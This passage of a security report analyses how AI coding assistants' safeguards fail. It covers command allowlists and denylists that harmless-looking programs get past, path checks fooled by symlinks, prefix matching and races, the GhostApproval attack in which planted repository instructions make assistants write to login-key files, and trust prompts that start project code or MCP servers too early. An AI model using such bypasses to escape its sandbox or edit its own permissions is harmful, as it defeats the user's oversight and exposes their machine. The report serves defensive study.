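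Pillar Security reported the flaw on 11 August 2025. Cursor called it a "systemic issue" in September and fixed it in January 2026. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail*, the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, the flaw occurs only when Cursor runs commands automatically with the allowlist on, and version 2.3 fixes it. Cursor now asks for approval whenever its server cannot classify a command. That reverses the unsafe default, but checking the text of `git branch` still gives no information about the variables Git will read.

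Cursor's new security guidelines discourage allowlists, and its documentation, as Lisichkin quotes it, calls the feature "best-effort". Liu and colleagues cite the same flaw as evidence that existing limits on execution are inadequate. Lisichkin would abandon allowlists and let assistants run any command inside an isolated environment, but isolation would not stop harmful calls that an assistant can write into source code and the developer then runs outside that environment.

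### Harmful arguments in eight products

The advisories show that individual vendors overlooked particular arguments. Li tested how common the problem is by taking documented features from the manual pages of programs on the strict allowlist. Of 57 such cases, 55 produced an effect that the read-only policy prohibits, and 18 of those started another program. All eight checkers approved some of them:

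| Product | Harmful cases allowed (of 55) | Of these, cases that start a program (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 9 | Not reported |
| Mistral Vibe | 20 | 7 |
| Codex CLI | 39 | 8 |
| Gemini CLI | 41 | 10 |
| OpenCode | 41 | 10 |
| Roo Code | 41 | 10 |
| Cline | 44 | 16 |
| Qwen Code | 47 | 12 |

Codex CLI and Gemini CLI allowed 4 per cent or less of the grammar cases but more than 70 per cent of these 55. Their parsers are good, but these cases did not test parsing. An early prototype of Li's own gate, ShellPlan, also allowed 32 of the 55 before Li added rules for each program's arguments.

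The harmful cases relied on variables set on the same line as the command, options or embedded instructions that start another program, and arguments that name an output file. Mistral Vibe probably did better than most because it has hand-written protections for 15 programs and a check for paths outside the workspace, but it still approved more than a third of the harmful cases. Li sees this as a weakness of filtering arguments by listing forbidden ones. Continue approved the fewest harmful cases, but it also escalated 11 per cent of harmless commands in the earlier test, so some of its advantage comes from general caution.

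The 55 cases are a collection of known features, not a sample of what assistants run. The reference policy is also strict, so a developer who expects `sort` to write files would not call every one of these approvals a mistake. The approvals are a concern for users who allowlisted `sort` because it seemed unable to change anything.

Li's live trials show that an allowlist can also defeat a deny rule. In two products, an allowlisted text-processing program started a second program that the user's settings either forbade or allowed only with approval. The products checked the first program but not the second.

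The totals for these directly prompted trials under restrictive rules, 32 of 33 and 24 of 33, include parsing faults, Qwen Code's rule-order fault and a fault in how one product combines approval with its sandbox, as well as list gaps. The gates were on and working, since all 56 control runs allowed harmless commands and stopped forbidden ones. In another 13 trials per model under permissive settings, the effect occurred 13 times with gpt-5.6-luna and 10 times with deepseek-v4.1-flash. Li reports these separately because the products' documented defaults allowed the actions.

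### When everything else is permitted

Like OpenCode, some other products approved far more of Li's 968 attack templates under a denylist than under the strict policy. With a broad allowlist and ten forbidden programs, the share of approved attacks rose from 43.3 to 87.0 per cent in Qwen Code, from 4.2 to 22.3 in Gemini CLI and from 2.1 to 7.2 in Codex CLI. Roo Code and Mistral Vibe also approved more, while Cline and Continue gave the same results under both policies. Li chose the templates for their effects under the strict policy, so some of the increase may come from actions that the looser policy is meant to permit.

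In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) studied denylists that developers had written themselves. One project had six rules to protect its environment files, which hold settings and often passwords or keys. The rules blocked `cat`, `head`, `tail`, `less`, `more` and `grep` when their arguments named such a file. All six programs print text from a file, so the list was evidently meant to keep the contents off the screen and out of the model's input. Chen and Lin found other ordinary programs, normally used for different jobs, that print the same contents. An attacker needs only one of them to get around the rules, and doesn't have to exploit a bug.

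To measure this, Chen and Lin define an operation by its result, such as "the contents of this file appear in the output". A denylist *L* can then stand in three relations to an operation *o* on a particular machine:

- *L* blocks *o* if it refuses at least one command that performs *o*.
- *L* fully blocks *o* if it blocks *o* and refuses every command, with whatever arguments, that performs *o*.
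- *L* incompletely blocks *o* if it blocks *o* but at least one command that performs *o* gets past it.

The six-rule list only partly blocks reading environment files. It doesn't block reading a README at all, but that isn't a gap under the definition because nobody tried to prevent it.

The preprint's formula for "fully blocked" contains a stray negation. As printed, it requires the list to refuse none of the commands that perform the operation and also to refuse at least one, which is impossible. This report uses the intended meaning, given in the sentence below the formula.

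Applying the definition means inferring what a list's writer wanted from what they wrote. Chen and Lin argue that people who care about an operation will block at least one obvious way of doing it, and that they keep their lists short to avoid obstructing work. This is plausible for the environment files, but less certain for someone who forbade `rm` only because a model had once deleted the wrong folder, and who never expected the rule to stop an attacker.

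### Testing 1,709 denylists by running commands

Chen and Lin's program, ShellSieve, uses a language model to suggest gaps but does not rely on the model's word for them. It works in four steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 receives a program's documentation and proposes arguments with which that program alone, without help from another, might perform one of seven file operations.
2. ShellSieve runs the proposal in a sandbox on newly created files and checks the result. For reading, a random marker placed in the file must appear in the output. For deletion, the file must be gone.
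3. If the check fails, the model receives the error messages and can revise its proposal, up to five times.
4. ShellSieve does the same for the commands that a denylist refuses, which shows what the list blocks. It then looks for unlisted programs that perform the same operations.

The seven operations are reading, writing, creating, deleting and copying files, and changing their permissions or owner. They do not include network activity, so a leak like the one in CVE-2025-55284 would not count. The test machine was a standard Debian Linux container, and the evaluation took three hours and cost $25.

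The 1,709 lists contain 13,332 rules and come from public GitHub projects. Of these lists, 1,000 are a random sample from projects that use Claude Code, 573 are from projects that use OpenCode and 136 are from projects that use Codex. Among lists that block a given operation, the share that do so incompletely ranges from 69.0 to 98.6 per cent across the seven operations. The true rates could be higher because the model may have missed some bypasses, but ShellSieve ran every bypass in the count and each one passed its check.

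The problem also affected more popular projects. Those with at least 1,000 GitHub stars had the lowest rates for four of the seven operations, but only 11 lists came from such projects. When the lists were grouped by popularity or by assistant, every group had a rate of at least 44.4 per cent for every operation.

Vendors' own lists can have gaps too. In Claude Code's auto mode, a built-in list names interpreters, shells and script runners that a model must review even if the user's allowlist would approve them. Chen and Lin worked out the list's contents by experiment and found that it omitted a standard program that can run arbitrary code. Anthropic was still considering their report when they published.

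### Why the authors of denylists miss commands

Chen and Lin tested three explanations. They found support for ignorance and versatility and rejected what they call a semantic gap.

Some gaps come from ignorance, because people who write these lists leave out programs they don't know. To test this, Chen and Lin ranked programs by how many Debian users have them installed, according to a public survey. Less common programs were more likely to be bypasses. Their preprint is inconsistent about deletion. They first write that popularity makes essentially no difference there, then that the effect appears for all seven operations. It is safer to conclude that the evidence supports the effect only for the other six.

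One possible explanation is versatility, meaning that people who write the lists deliberately leave a program off because it has legitimate uses. The 35 programs that perform several of the operations got past a median of 664 lists each, compared with 281 for the 109 programs that perform only one. The difference is unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.006), though it is small on the scale Chen and Lin use. It does not show that anyone left the programs out deliberately, because a program that can do more things has more chances to get past some list, whatever the list's writers intended.

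The rejected explanation was that a program's apparent purpose hides its dangerous ability. Chen and Lin compared programs whose short, community-written help page mentions an operation with programs whose page does not. If hidden abilities were the main cause, bypasses should be more common in the second group. Bypasses made up 40.1 per cent of the first group and 5.7 per cent of the second. But programs whose page mentions an operation are also more likely to be able to perform it, so the comparison would be more convincing if it covered only programs that can. It does show that a list's author who thinks of looking up the program can easily find many of the missed abilities.

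### The cost of completing a denylist

Looking up every program for a denylist is a lot of work. Blocking all reading on the test machine would mean adding 217 commands on average, compared with 97 for writing, 54 for deletion and only three for changes to file permissions. A complete denylist is therefore realistic for a few narrow operations, but hardly possible for reading, which has to be blocked to protect passwords and keys.

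The 217 may include several ways of using the same program, since the comparison of versatile and single-purpose programs covers only 144. The number also applies to one basic Debian installation. A developer's machine usually has more software, and any extra program that can print a file leaves another gap in the list.

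## Why do path checks fail to keep an assistant inside the project folder?

An assistant's built-in file tools avoid the quoting and expansion problems of command lines, but they still need a path check to decide whether a file is inside the workspace. The check can't rely on the text of the path alone, because the operating system may resolve a path that appears to be inside the workspace to a location outside it.

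### How a path becomes a file

Suppose the workspace is `/home/ana/shop` and the model generates a request to edit `assets/../notes.txt`. The operating system starts in the workspace and resolves the path one part at a time. It enters `assets`, goes up one level because of the two dots, and looks for `notes.txt` there. If `assets` is an ordinary folder, the edit reaches `/home/ana/shop/notes.txt`.

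If `assets` is a symbolic link to `/srv/media/images`, the system resolves the `..` in `assets/../notes.txt` from the link's target, so the edit changes `/srv/media/notes.txt`. A program that only simplifies the path as text would cancel `assets` against the `..` and get `notes.txt` in the folder that contains `assets`. To find the canonical path, the harness has to look up where each part leads in the file system.

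Hard links are harder to detect than symbolic links. A hard link is a second name for the same file, so it contains no path to follow. If one name is in the workspace and the other is in the user's home folder, the canonical path of the first is still inside the workspace, and the check passes. The file's metadata includes the number of names but not their locations. Git does not store hard links, so cloning a repository can't bring one in, but unpacking an archive can create one, as can a program already running on the machine.

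Different spellings of a path can also lead to the same file. Windows and macOS normally ignore letter case in file names. Windows also keeps short versions of long names for old programs and lets a path name one of several data streams within a file. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman found that products usually handled trivial variations, such as extra dots, but missed others. Some products protected a sensitive settings file by checking whether the path ended in its exact name, which fails when the letter case is different. The release notes *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.233* record an August 2026 fix for an alternative Windows spelling that got past Claude Code's check for network locations. A more reliable check compares the identifiers that the operating system gives files, usually a pair of numbers for the disk and the file.

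### Two folders whose names share a beginning

Early versions of Claude Code compared paths as text. The function that Beber, in *InversePrompt*, recovered from the program removed the relative parts of the requested path and then tested whether the result began with the path of the working directory. Take these two paths:

- workspace: `/home/ana/shop`
- requested file: `/home/ana/shop-archive/customers.csv`

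The second path begins with all 14 characters of the first, so the check passes, although `shop-archive` is a separate folder next to the workspace. Developers often have folders like this, such as a backup or an older version of the same project. Beber showed that Claude Code would read files in such a folder without asking.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025) attributes the path-check flaw to "prefix matching instead of canonical path comparison". To exploit it, an attacker had to get untrusted text into the model's context and find or create a folder whose path began with the same characters as the project folder's path. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 0.2.111.

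The repair consists of resolving both paths and then comparing them part by part. Resolving alone would not help in this example, because neither path contains a link and the longer one still begins with the same 14 characters. As lists of parts, however, the two are different:

- workspace: home, ana, shop
- requested file: home, ana, shop-archive, customers.csv

A file is inside the workspace only if its list of path parts starts with the workspace's full list. Here the third parts differ, so the check rejects the file. If a link inside `shop` pointed to the archive, comparing the paths without first resolving the link would wrongly place the file inside the workspace, because the unresolved path starts with the workspace's three parts.

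Beber looked for this flaw because Anthropic's Filesystem MCP Server, a separate helper program, had contained the same one (CVE-2025-53110). That server also had a flaw involving symbolic links. Beber reports that Claude Code shared this second flaw, but that it was outside the scope of the product's restrictions.

According to OSV's *GHSA-66m2-gx93-v996* (2025), links also let Claude Code reach files that a user had denied it access to, because the check ignored links. Vulners' *CVE-2026-25724* describes the same kind of gap in versions before 2.1.7, so the first repair had not covered every case. Links can also make deletion unsafe. The release notes *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.205* list a July 2026 fix for Windows, where removing a worktree (an extra working copy of a repository) could delete files outside it if it contained a link to another folder.

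### GhostApproval

The best-known case is *GhostApproval*, an attack on six assistants that the cloud security company Wiz published on 8 July 2026. The assistants are Amazon Q Developer, Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Google Antigravity and Windsurf. The attacker prepares a repository in which an apparent settings file is a symbolic link to a sensitive file in the developer's home folder. The repository also contains instructions for the assistant to add a line to the settings file. When the developer clones the project and asks the assistant to set it up, the assistant writes the line to the sensitive file.

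Wiz mainly targeted two files. One lists the keys that can be used to log in to the machine remotely, so an attacker who adds a key can log in without a password. According to The Hacker News, this works only if the machine runs a login service that the attacker can reach. The other is the shell's startup file, whose contents run the next time the developer opens a terminal. There is no sign that anyone has used the attack outside research.

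All six products followed the link, but they differed in what they showed the user and when they wrote the file:

| Product | What the user saw | Vendor's response by 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A prompt naming the link | Rejected the report; current versions warn |
| Cursor | A preview of the change, naming the link | Fixed in version 3.0 |
| Google Antigravity | A prompt naming the link | Fixed on 22 May |
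| Amazon Q Developer | An Undo button after the write | Fixed on 27 May |
| Windsurf | Accept and Reject buttons after the write | Acknowledged the report on 23 June; no fix |
| Augment | Nothing, for reads or writes | Acknowledged the report on 24 February; no fix |

The table combines three separate faults. One is that the path check lets the assistant follow a link out of the workspace. This would be a fault even in a product that never asked for approval, as Augment's behaviour shows. In Wiz's read test, Augment followed a link to a file of mock cloud credentials outside the project and reported in the chat that the project contained a key.

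An approval prompt is at fault if it displays the unresolved path. In Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity, the user could refuse the edit, but the prompt named what looked like a harmless project file. In Claude Code, the model's reasoning text identified the file as a link to a settings file elsewhere, yet the prompt described only an edit to `project_settings.json`. The harness builds the prompt from the requested path, so even when the model has identified the real target, the user won't see it there unless the harness checks the target itself.

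Windsurf wrote changes to disk before the user answered. Its buttons looked like a request for permission but could only reverse a change already made, so correcting their labels would not fix the problem. If the change adds a login key, a few seconds may be enough for an attacker to use it, and the key stays there much longer if the developer walks away from the screen.

Wiz recommends that vendors resolve links before showing a prompt, warn clearly when the target is outside the workspace, and never write before the user has agreed. A harness that refused all writes outside the workspace would stop this attack without any prompt, but it would also block the occasional legitimate edit there.

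### What each vendor did

Amazon, Cursor and Google treated the report as a vulnerability. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes the Amazon Q flaw as missing validation of symbolic links and lists the fix in version 1.69.0 of the language server, the background program that the Amazon Q plugins share. The server normally updates itself, and AWS advises users whose network prevents this to install the latest version of the plugin. OSV's *CVE-2026-12958* (2026) rates the flaw 8.5 out of 10.

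Google told Wiz that it was still considering whether to assign a CVE. Wiz lists Augment and Windsurf as "In Progress", though both companies had only acknowledged the report. Neither appears to have announced a fix since, though either may have released one without announcing it.

Wiz says that Cursor published the CVE and released the fix on 5 June, but NVD's *CVE-2026-50549 Detail* has a publication date of 25 June. According to Lutra Security's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026), the CVE number was reserved on 4 June and the record became public on 25 June, so Wiz's date probably refers to Cursor's own announcement.

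Sources disagree on when Claude Code added its link warning. Wiz submitted its report on 14 February 2026, and Anthropic closed it the next day. On 7 July, Anthropic told Wiz that the warning had shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before the report, as a result of an internal review. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools left developers* places the warning around the time that Wiz revealed its findings.

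Anthropic's date is the only precise one, and ITPro offers no evidence against it. ITPro may have based its timing on Wiz's remark that versions from 2.1.173 resolve links and warn before writes to sensitive files, but that could just be the version Wiz had when it checked again. However, Wiz also lists version 2.1.42 as affected, which came after 2.1.32, and its screenshots show a prompt with no warning. If Anthropic and Wiz are both right, the February warning existed but did not appear in the case Wiz tested. The visible entries in Anthropic's changelog for 5 February don't mention a warning, but the page collapses long lists of changes, so the changelog doesn't settle the matter. A user who wants the warning should have version 2.1.173 or later.

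### The dispute over consent

Anthropic rejected the report because the scenario "falls outside our current threat model". The user has to confirm that they trust the folder before a session starts, and in Wiz's scenario they also approve the edit. In Anthropic's view, the user is therefore responsible for a malicious link in a folder they chose to trust.

Wiz accepts that the position is coherent but replies that consent requires accurate information. It calls the consent "formally present but substantively empty" because a user who sees the name of a project file can't make a meaningful decision about the file that holds their login keys.

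Anthropic's argument is stronger for the decision to trust the folder than for the decision to approve the edit. If trusting a folder already lets the project run code through its settings, an attacker gains little from adding a link. But the assistant asks for approval before an edit because trust in a folder does not cover every later action. A user can hardly be responsible for checking a target that the prompt doesn't show, particularly when the harness could find it with a single request to the file system.

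Wiz's table shows that three of six vendors treated the behaviour as a vulnerability and fixed it, though Wiz calls this "the majority of vendors". One of the three was Google, which owns Wiz, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique*. Wiz still rated the flaw in Google's Antigravity critical, and its findings have independent support. The Hacker News reports that Adversa AI had published the same pattern in May under the name SymJack, covering six assistants, including Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Grok Build.

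Anthropic has since moved closer to Wiz's view in practice. On 30 October 2026, it added a setting that makes Claude Code's editing tools refuse paths outside the working directories in every permission mode. The user or an administrator has to turn it on, and it applies only to the editing tools, so a shell command can still write elsewhere unless something else blocks it.

### When the file system changes after the check

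When the harness resolves a path, it finds only where the path leads at that moment. If the later write uses the path again, the operating system resolves it again, and by then another program may have replaced an ordinary file with a link that leads outside the project folder. Security researchers call this a check-then-use race, or a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

The other program could be a background process that an earlier command left running. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman describe how a sandbox can make this worse. A command inside the sandbox can create a link to a forbidden location, but the operating system stops it from writing through the link. The assistant's own file tools run outside the sandbox. They cannot create links, but they will follow the one the command created and write to the forbidden location. They say that following links was not a security issue before sandboxes,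 because a malicious command could write to the target directly. GhostApproval is an exception because the repository already contains the link, so the attack needs no command.

The race window can be short if the harness writes right after it checks the path. An approval prompt makes the window much longer when the harness resolves the path, shows the result and waits for the user, who may take minutes to answer.

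Some products have a gap that attackers can exploit without a race condition. Resolving a path usually fails if nothing exists there, which is common because assistants often create new files. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman found that most agents responded to the error by using the unresolved path. An attacker could therefore use a link to create a new file anywhere the user could write.

Cursor's CVE-2026-50549 is one example. According to NVD, Cursor resolved the target path before each write, but if this failed, it fell back to the original path and wrote without approval. An attacker could make this fail by choosing a target that did not exist or by removing permission to read the path. The files within reach included the helper program for Cursor's sandbox, and replacing it would let later commands run without limits. In the case Wiz tested, by contrast, the user clicked Accept. The Hacker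 News reports that Cursor credits both Wiz and Cato AI Labs, so the CVE may cover two routes to the same flaw.

When a check fails, the harness should refuse or escalate. To create a new file, it can resolve the existing folder that will contain the file and require that nothing there already has the new name, not even a link whose target is missing.

Ashkenazi and Tsukerman count 43 file-system reports, nine of which led to CVEs, so the public CVE catalogue is a poor guide to path flaws too. The rows of their table add up to 42 reports, not 43, across 15 products.

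### Opening a file without trusting its path twice

The way to close the race is to stop using the path after the check. When a program opens a file or folder, the operating system gives it a handle, which refers to the opened object itself. If somebody later renames the object or puts a link in its place, the handle still refers to the original. A harness can use handles to walk to a file:

1. It opens the workspace folder when the session starts and keeps the handle.
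2. It opens the next folder in the path relative to that handle, and tells the operating system to fail if the name belongs to a link. It repeats this for each further folder and refuses any part that consists of two dots.
3. It opens the file itself in the same way, but without emptying it, because emptying the wrong file would already do damage.
4. It examines the opened file through the handle. The file should be an ordinary one, and if it has more than one name, a hard link may connect it to a place outside the workspace.
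5. It writes through the same handle.

If an attacker replaces the folder `config` with a link during this process, before the harness opens it, the open fails. If the replacement comes later, the harness already holds the original folder and continues there. Either way, the write doesn't go through the link. Since version 5.6, released in 2020, Linux has had a single system call, `openat2`, that performs the whole walk and can refuse to leave the starting folder.

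The harness can also open the file before it shows the approval prompt and keep the handle until the user answers, so that the prompt describes the same file the harness will write. This makes the path check what this report calls a built-in defence, because no second component interprets the path after the check.

Many legitimate projects contain links, so refusing every link would interfere with ordinary work. Some repositories link shared folders into several packages, and the package manager pnpm uses both symbolic and hard links to avoid storing the same library many times. A more tolerant harness can follow a link itself, one path component at a time, and escalate only when the link leads out of the workspace. For hard links, it can write the new content to a temporary file in the same folder, then rename that file to the original name. This replaces the name inside the workspace and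 leaves the file outside unchanged, but the two names no longer share their contents.

None of this helps with shell commands, which open files themselves. The harness can only check the paths it finds in the command's text. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman found that allowing edits in Claude Code also allowed commands that move and copy files within the workspace, without all the path restrictions that applied to the editing tools. As recently as 9 November 2026, Anthropic had to extend its path checks for `cp` and `mv` to commands that give the program's full path instead of its short name.

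### Why repository metadata needs protection

Even a perfect path check would allow some dangerous writes, because some files inside the workspace control programs outside it. Git keeps a project's settings in the project's `.git` folder, which can also contain hooks, scripts that Git runs automatically at certain moments, such as before a commit. Anyone who can write a hook or change the settings can make Git run code with the developer's full privileges the next time it is used, perhaps long after the assistant's session has ended.

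Git doesn't copy hooks or local settings when it clones a repository, so a stranger's project normally arrives without them. An assistant that writes to `.git` on an attacker's behalf removes this protection. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman point to a Git setting that names a program for monitoring file changes. If the assistant changes that setting, editors based on VS Code immediately start the program the attacker chose.

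The assistant's own settings files are just as sensitive. They can contain the command that starts an MCP server, or a rule that lets the assistant run any shell command without asking. If the harness lets the model edit them like ordinary project files, the model can change its own permissions.

The harness can't make the whole `.git` folder read-only, because an ordinary commit has to write there. It can block the editing tools from the folder, let Git itself make normal changes, and protect the settings and hooks more strictly than the rest. The protection has to include the folders above a sensitive file. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman found rules that guarded a settings file but not the folder containing it, so an attacker could get around them by moving or renaming folders.

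A rule that protects only `.git` would miss a bare repository, which contains Git's metadata without a working copy of the files and can be in a folder with any name. Doolpa (2026), writing about a Cursor flaw that let code run through Git hooks (CVE-2026-26268), reports a suggestion from the security company Novee that Git should refuse by default to run hooks from bare repositories nested inside a project.

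Claude Code normally asks before writing to `.git`, its own settings folder `.claude`, VS Code's settings or shell startup files. Matins (2026) reports that a change around the start of May 2026 removed these prompts in the mode that skips permission checks, where only catastrophic deletions still cause a prompt. The October setting against writes outside the working directories also applies in that mode, but it doesn't protect `.git` or `.claude` inside the project.

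## What does the prompt to trust a folder protect against?

A stranger's project can contain files that change how a coding assistant works. The trust prompt is meant to stop the harness from acting on these files until the user accepts the folder. Settings can grant permissions or set environment variables. Hooks name commands that the harness runs at fixed moments, such as the start of a session, and other files define MCP servers for it to start. The harness can act on these files without the model proposing anything, so the commands in them may never go through the command gate.

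The trust prompt gives no further protection once the user accepts it. A hidden instruction in a README can steer the model just as well in a trusted folder, so the user then depends on the command gate, the path check and any sandbox.

Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, explain that teams keep such files in the repository so that everyone who clones it gets the same hooks and tools without setting them up. But anyone who can commit to the repository can change the files, and code reviewers tend to treat them as metadata rather than as something that will run on their machines.

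Code editors had trust prompts before coding assistants did. In Visual Studio Code, extensions can check whether the user trusts the current folder and switch off risky functions if the user doesn't. Sonar, a company that makes code-analysis tools, points out that a malicious project can still take over the machine, but only after the user has marked it as trusted.

### What has to wait for the answer

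Suppose a developer clones a stranger's project called `shop` and starts an assistant in its folder. A safe start-up goes in this order:

1. The harness reads the user's own settings and its record of trusted folders, both of which it keeps outside the project.
2. It looks for the folder's canonical path in that record. Nothing inside the folder may influence the result, because an attacker may have written all of it.
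3. If the path isn't in the record, the harness shows the trust prompt. Until the user answers, it must not apply the project's settings, run its hooks, start its MCP servers or send anything to an address that the project has chosen. It also must not run other programs that take instructions from the folder, and Git is one of them.
4. If the user refuses, the harness closes or continues without the project's configuration.
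5. If the user accepts, it records the path and loads the configuration.

In an analysis of two Claude Code flaws, Crosley proposes a stricter rule for the third step, under which the harness interprets nothing in the folder until the user has explicitly trusted its path. That rule is easier to verify, but a harness that follows it can't show the user which MCP servers are about to start, because it would have to read the project's files to find out. Reading a file to display its contents is much less dangerous than acting on it, as long as the contents can't change the decision.

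### Programs that started too early

Donenfeld and Vanunu, who work at the security company Check Point, found that Claude Code broke this order (CVE-2025-59536). Claude Code asked for approval before it started a project's MCP servers, but the project's own settings could give that approval in advance, and the harness applied those settings before the user had answered the trust prompt. In the researchers' test, the server's start command opened a calculator while the trust prompt was still on screen. They reported the flaw on 3 September 2025, and Anthropic had fixed it by 22 September. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw 8.7 out of 10 and lists 1.0.111 as the first fixed version. Since then, Claude Code has waited for the user to answer the trust prompt before starting the servers, even if the project's settings approve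 them.

The same researchers then found a leak that didn't involve running any code (CVE-2026-21852). A project could set the internet address to which Claude Code sends its requests to the model. Claude Code sent several requests before the user had answered the trust prompt, and each contained the user's API key, the secret that identifies an account and lets Anthropic bill it. Whoever controlled the address therefore received the key and could use it to run up charges and to read or delete files that the user's colleagues had put in shared storage on Anthropic's service.

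Accounts of the fix differ. Donenfeld and Vanunu say Claude Code now sends no requests until the user accepts the folder. Adversa AI's May 2026 report, *TrustFall*, says instead that version 2.0.65 stopped projects from setting the address. If only the first change was made, a user who accepts a malicious folder can still have the key stolen.

Other start-up tasks also ran project code. MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) describes a flaw in Claude Code that let plugins in a project run before the user had accepted the folder. It affected machines with version 3 or later of Yarn, a JavaScript package manager. Claude Code 1.0.39 fixed it.

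Git was harder to deal with because its local settings can make it start other programs. *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, by Nizry, a researcher at Sonar, describes a start-up log that showed Claude Code running `git status` before the trust prompt appeared. That command starts any file-monitoring program named in the project's Git settings. Anthropic removed the command from the start-up phase in version 2.0.34, but Nizry found that version 2.0.50 still ran five other Git commands before the user answered the trust prompt. Two of the more obvious settings had no effect because of the way Claude Code called Git. But another combination of settings made one of the commands start a program specified by the project, supposedly to check signatures.

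Nizry also found two ways to run code through Claude Code's own project settings. One setting names a script that supplies the API key, and the harness ran that script at start-up. The other was a hook that could run before the trust prompt. Anthropic had closed all of these routes by version 2.0.71, in December 2025.

Nizry writes that cloning or downloading a malicious project and starting Claude Code in it was enough for an attack. This is right for the attack through Claude Code's settings, because the settings file is an ordinary part of the repository. Cloning was not enough for the attack through Git, because it leaves out local Git settings, as Sonar had noted in an earlier article. The victim had to get the folder another way, such as by unpacking an archive.

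### The same mistake in code editors

That earlier article describes almost the same flaw in Visual Studio Code (CVE-2021-43891) and in the editors from JetBrains (CVE-2022-24346). Visual Studio Code came with a Git extension that its developers had declared safe for untrusted folders. The extension called Git several times before the trust prompt appeared, to show users useful information about the project as soon as they opened it. JetBrains had also left its Git plugin outside the protection of its trust feature. GitHub's Atom editor had no trust prompt, and GitHub chose to accept the risk.

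Microsoft and JetBrains both responded by keeping their Git integration switched off until the user trusts the folder. Anthropic's first repair, four years later, removed one Git command and left others in place. Sonar had already argued against that kind of repair in its article on the editors, saying that a list of safe Git settings would be very hard to draw up and that there would still be other ways to start a hidden program. Git's maintainers told Sonar that Git would always have potentially dangerous features, and that the remedy was to change what users expect of tools that call Git. Repairing the harness's start-up code one command at a time has the same problem as a denylist. If the harness runs no outside programs until the user answers the trust prompt, its developers don't need to identify which Git settings are dangerous.

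### Evidence of trust taken from the project itself

A harness can correctly hold everything back until the user trusts a folder and still misjudge whether to show the prompt. In CVE-2026-40068, Claude Code could treat a stranger's repository as one the user had already trusted.

The flaw involved Git worktrees, which let a developer keep a second working copy of a repository, with another branch, in a separate folder. The second copy's metadata includes a file that gives the location of the main repository's data. Claude Code used this file when deciding whether to trust a folder, presumably so that somebody who had trusted the main copy wouldn't have to answer the prompt again for each worktree. But it did not check that the folder really was a worktree of the repository named in the file. GitLab's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026) explains that an attacker could prepare a repository in which the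 file pointed to a folder the victim had already trusted. Claude Code then skipped the prompt and immediately ran the hooks in the attacker's project.

The attacker had to know or guess the path of a trusted folder, which is difficult when targeting random strangers but easier inside a company where everyone keeps the main project in the same place. According to Rapid7, the flaw affected versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83, and version 2.1.84 fixed it.

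The advisories don't describe how Anthropic now validates the file. A sound check has to rely on the trusted repository, because an attacker who controls only the new folder can write anything in it. Git's main repository keeps its own list of worktrees, which that attacker can't add to, so the harness can check whether the new folder is on the list. Asking the user again for every worktree would be simpler but would mean more prompts.

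A month earlier, Anthropic had fixed a more direct way to bypass the trust prompt. GitLab's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026) describes how Claude Code read the permission mode from the project's settings before it decided whether to show the prompt. If the project selected the mode that skips permission checks, Claude Code skipped the trust prompt too. According to Crosley, version 2.1.53 reversed the order, so the trust decision now comes first. Adversa AI describes the fix in two ways. In one, projects can no longer select this mode, while in the other they can, but the user then gets a second, red warning with "No, exit" already selected. The second description fits better with Crosley's.

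Crosley also advises users to keep their list of trusted folders short and not to trust a folder that holds all their projects. A stranger's repository cloned into such a folder might open without a trust prompt, and the stranger would not have to forge anything.

### What the prompt tells the user

Claude Code's trust prompt has changed at least twice, first giving more information and later less. In the summer of 2025 it read "Do you trust the files in this folder?" and mentioned that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission". Donenfeld and Vanunu took this to mean that another prompt would appear before anything ran. When they accepted the folder of a test project containing a hook, the hook ran at once.

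Anthropic treated this as a vulnerability even though the hook ran only after the user had answered the prompt. GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025) records the flaw as an "insufficient startup warning". The old prompt had not made clear that accepting would let Claude Code execute files in the folder without additional confirmation, so the fix was to reword it. The new prompt also warned that the project's MCP configuration could run commands. According to Adversa AI, users at that stage could trust everything, trust the folder with its MCP servers disabled, or refuse.

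Version 2.1 replaced this with a shorter prompt, with the question "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and a notice that Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files "here". The prompt doesn't mention MCP servers and no longer offers the choice to leave them out. When Adversa AI tested version 2.1.129, a repository could still both define an MCP server and include the setting that approves it. Pressing Enter once on the trust prompt started the server outside any sandbox, with the developer's full privileges, before the model had done anything.

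The word "here" wrongly suggests that the permission is limited to the folder. An MCP server started this way can read login keys and the source code of other projects. The short prompt, as Adversa quotes it, no longer contains the phrase "with your permission", which had led Donenfeld and Vanunu to expect a further question, but it still leaves out that execution may begin immediately and can reach the whole machine.

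Adversa AI tried the same kind of project on three other command-line assistants and got the same result:

| Product | Prompt mentions MCP servers | Prompt lists them | Answer already selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes, by name | Yes |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Yes |

Serge Malenkovich, a communications advisor at Adversa, told SecurityWeek that this makes it "a convention shared across agentic coding CLIs" and not a Claude Code issue. The table supports his point that the behaviour is shared. It is weaker evidence for Adversa's claim that the gap is "most acute" in Claude Code, because Copilot CLI's prompt gives just as little information about MCP servers. Adversa also bases that claim on Claude Code's several project settings that approve servers or tool calls in advance, but it does not give a comparable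 count for the other products.

Gemini CLI's list is the most informative of the four, but it shows only names, which the project's author picks. In the example in Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*, the malicious server is called "linter", the usual name for a tool that checks code for mistakes. If the list also showed the command behind each name, a careful reader could check it, though many users would not be able to judge it.

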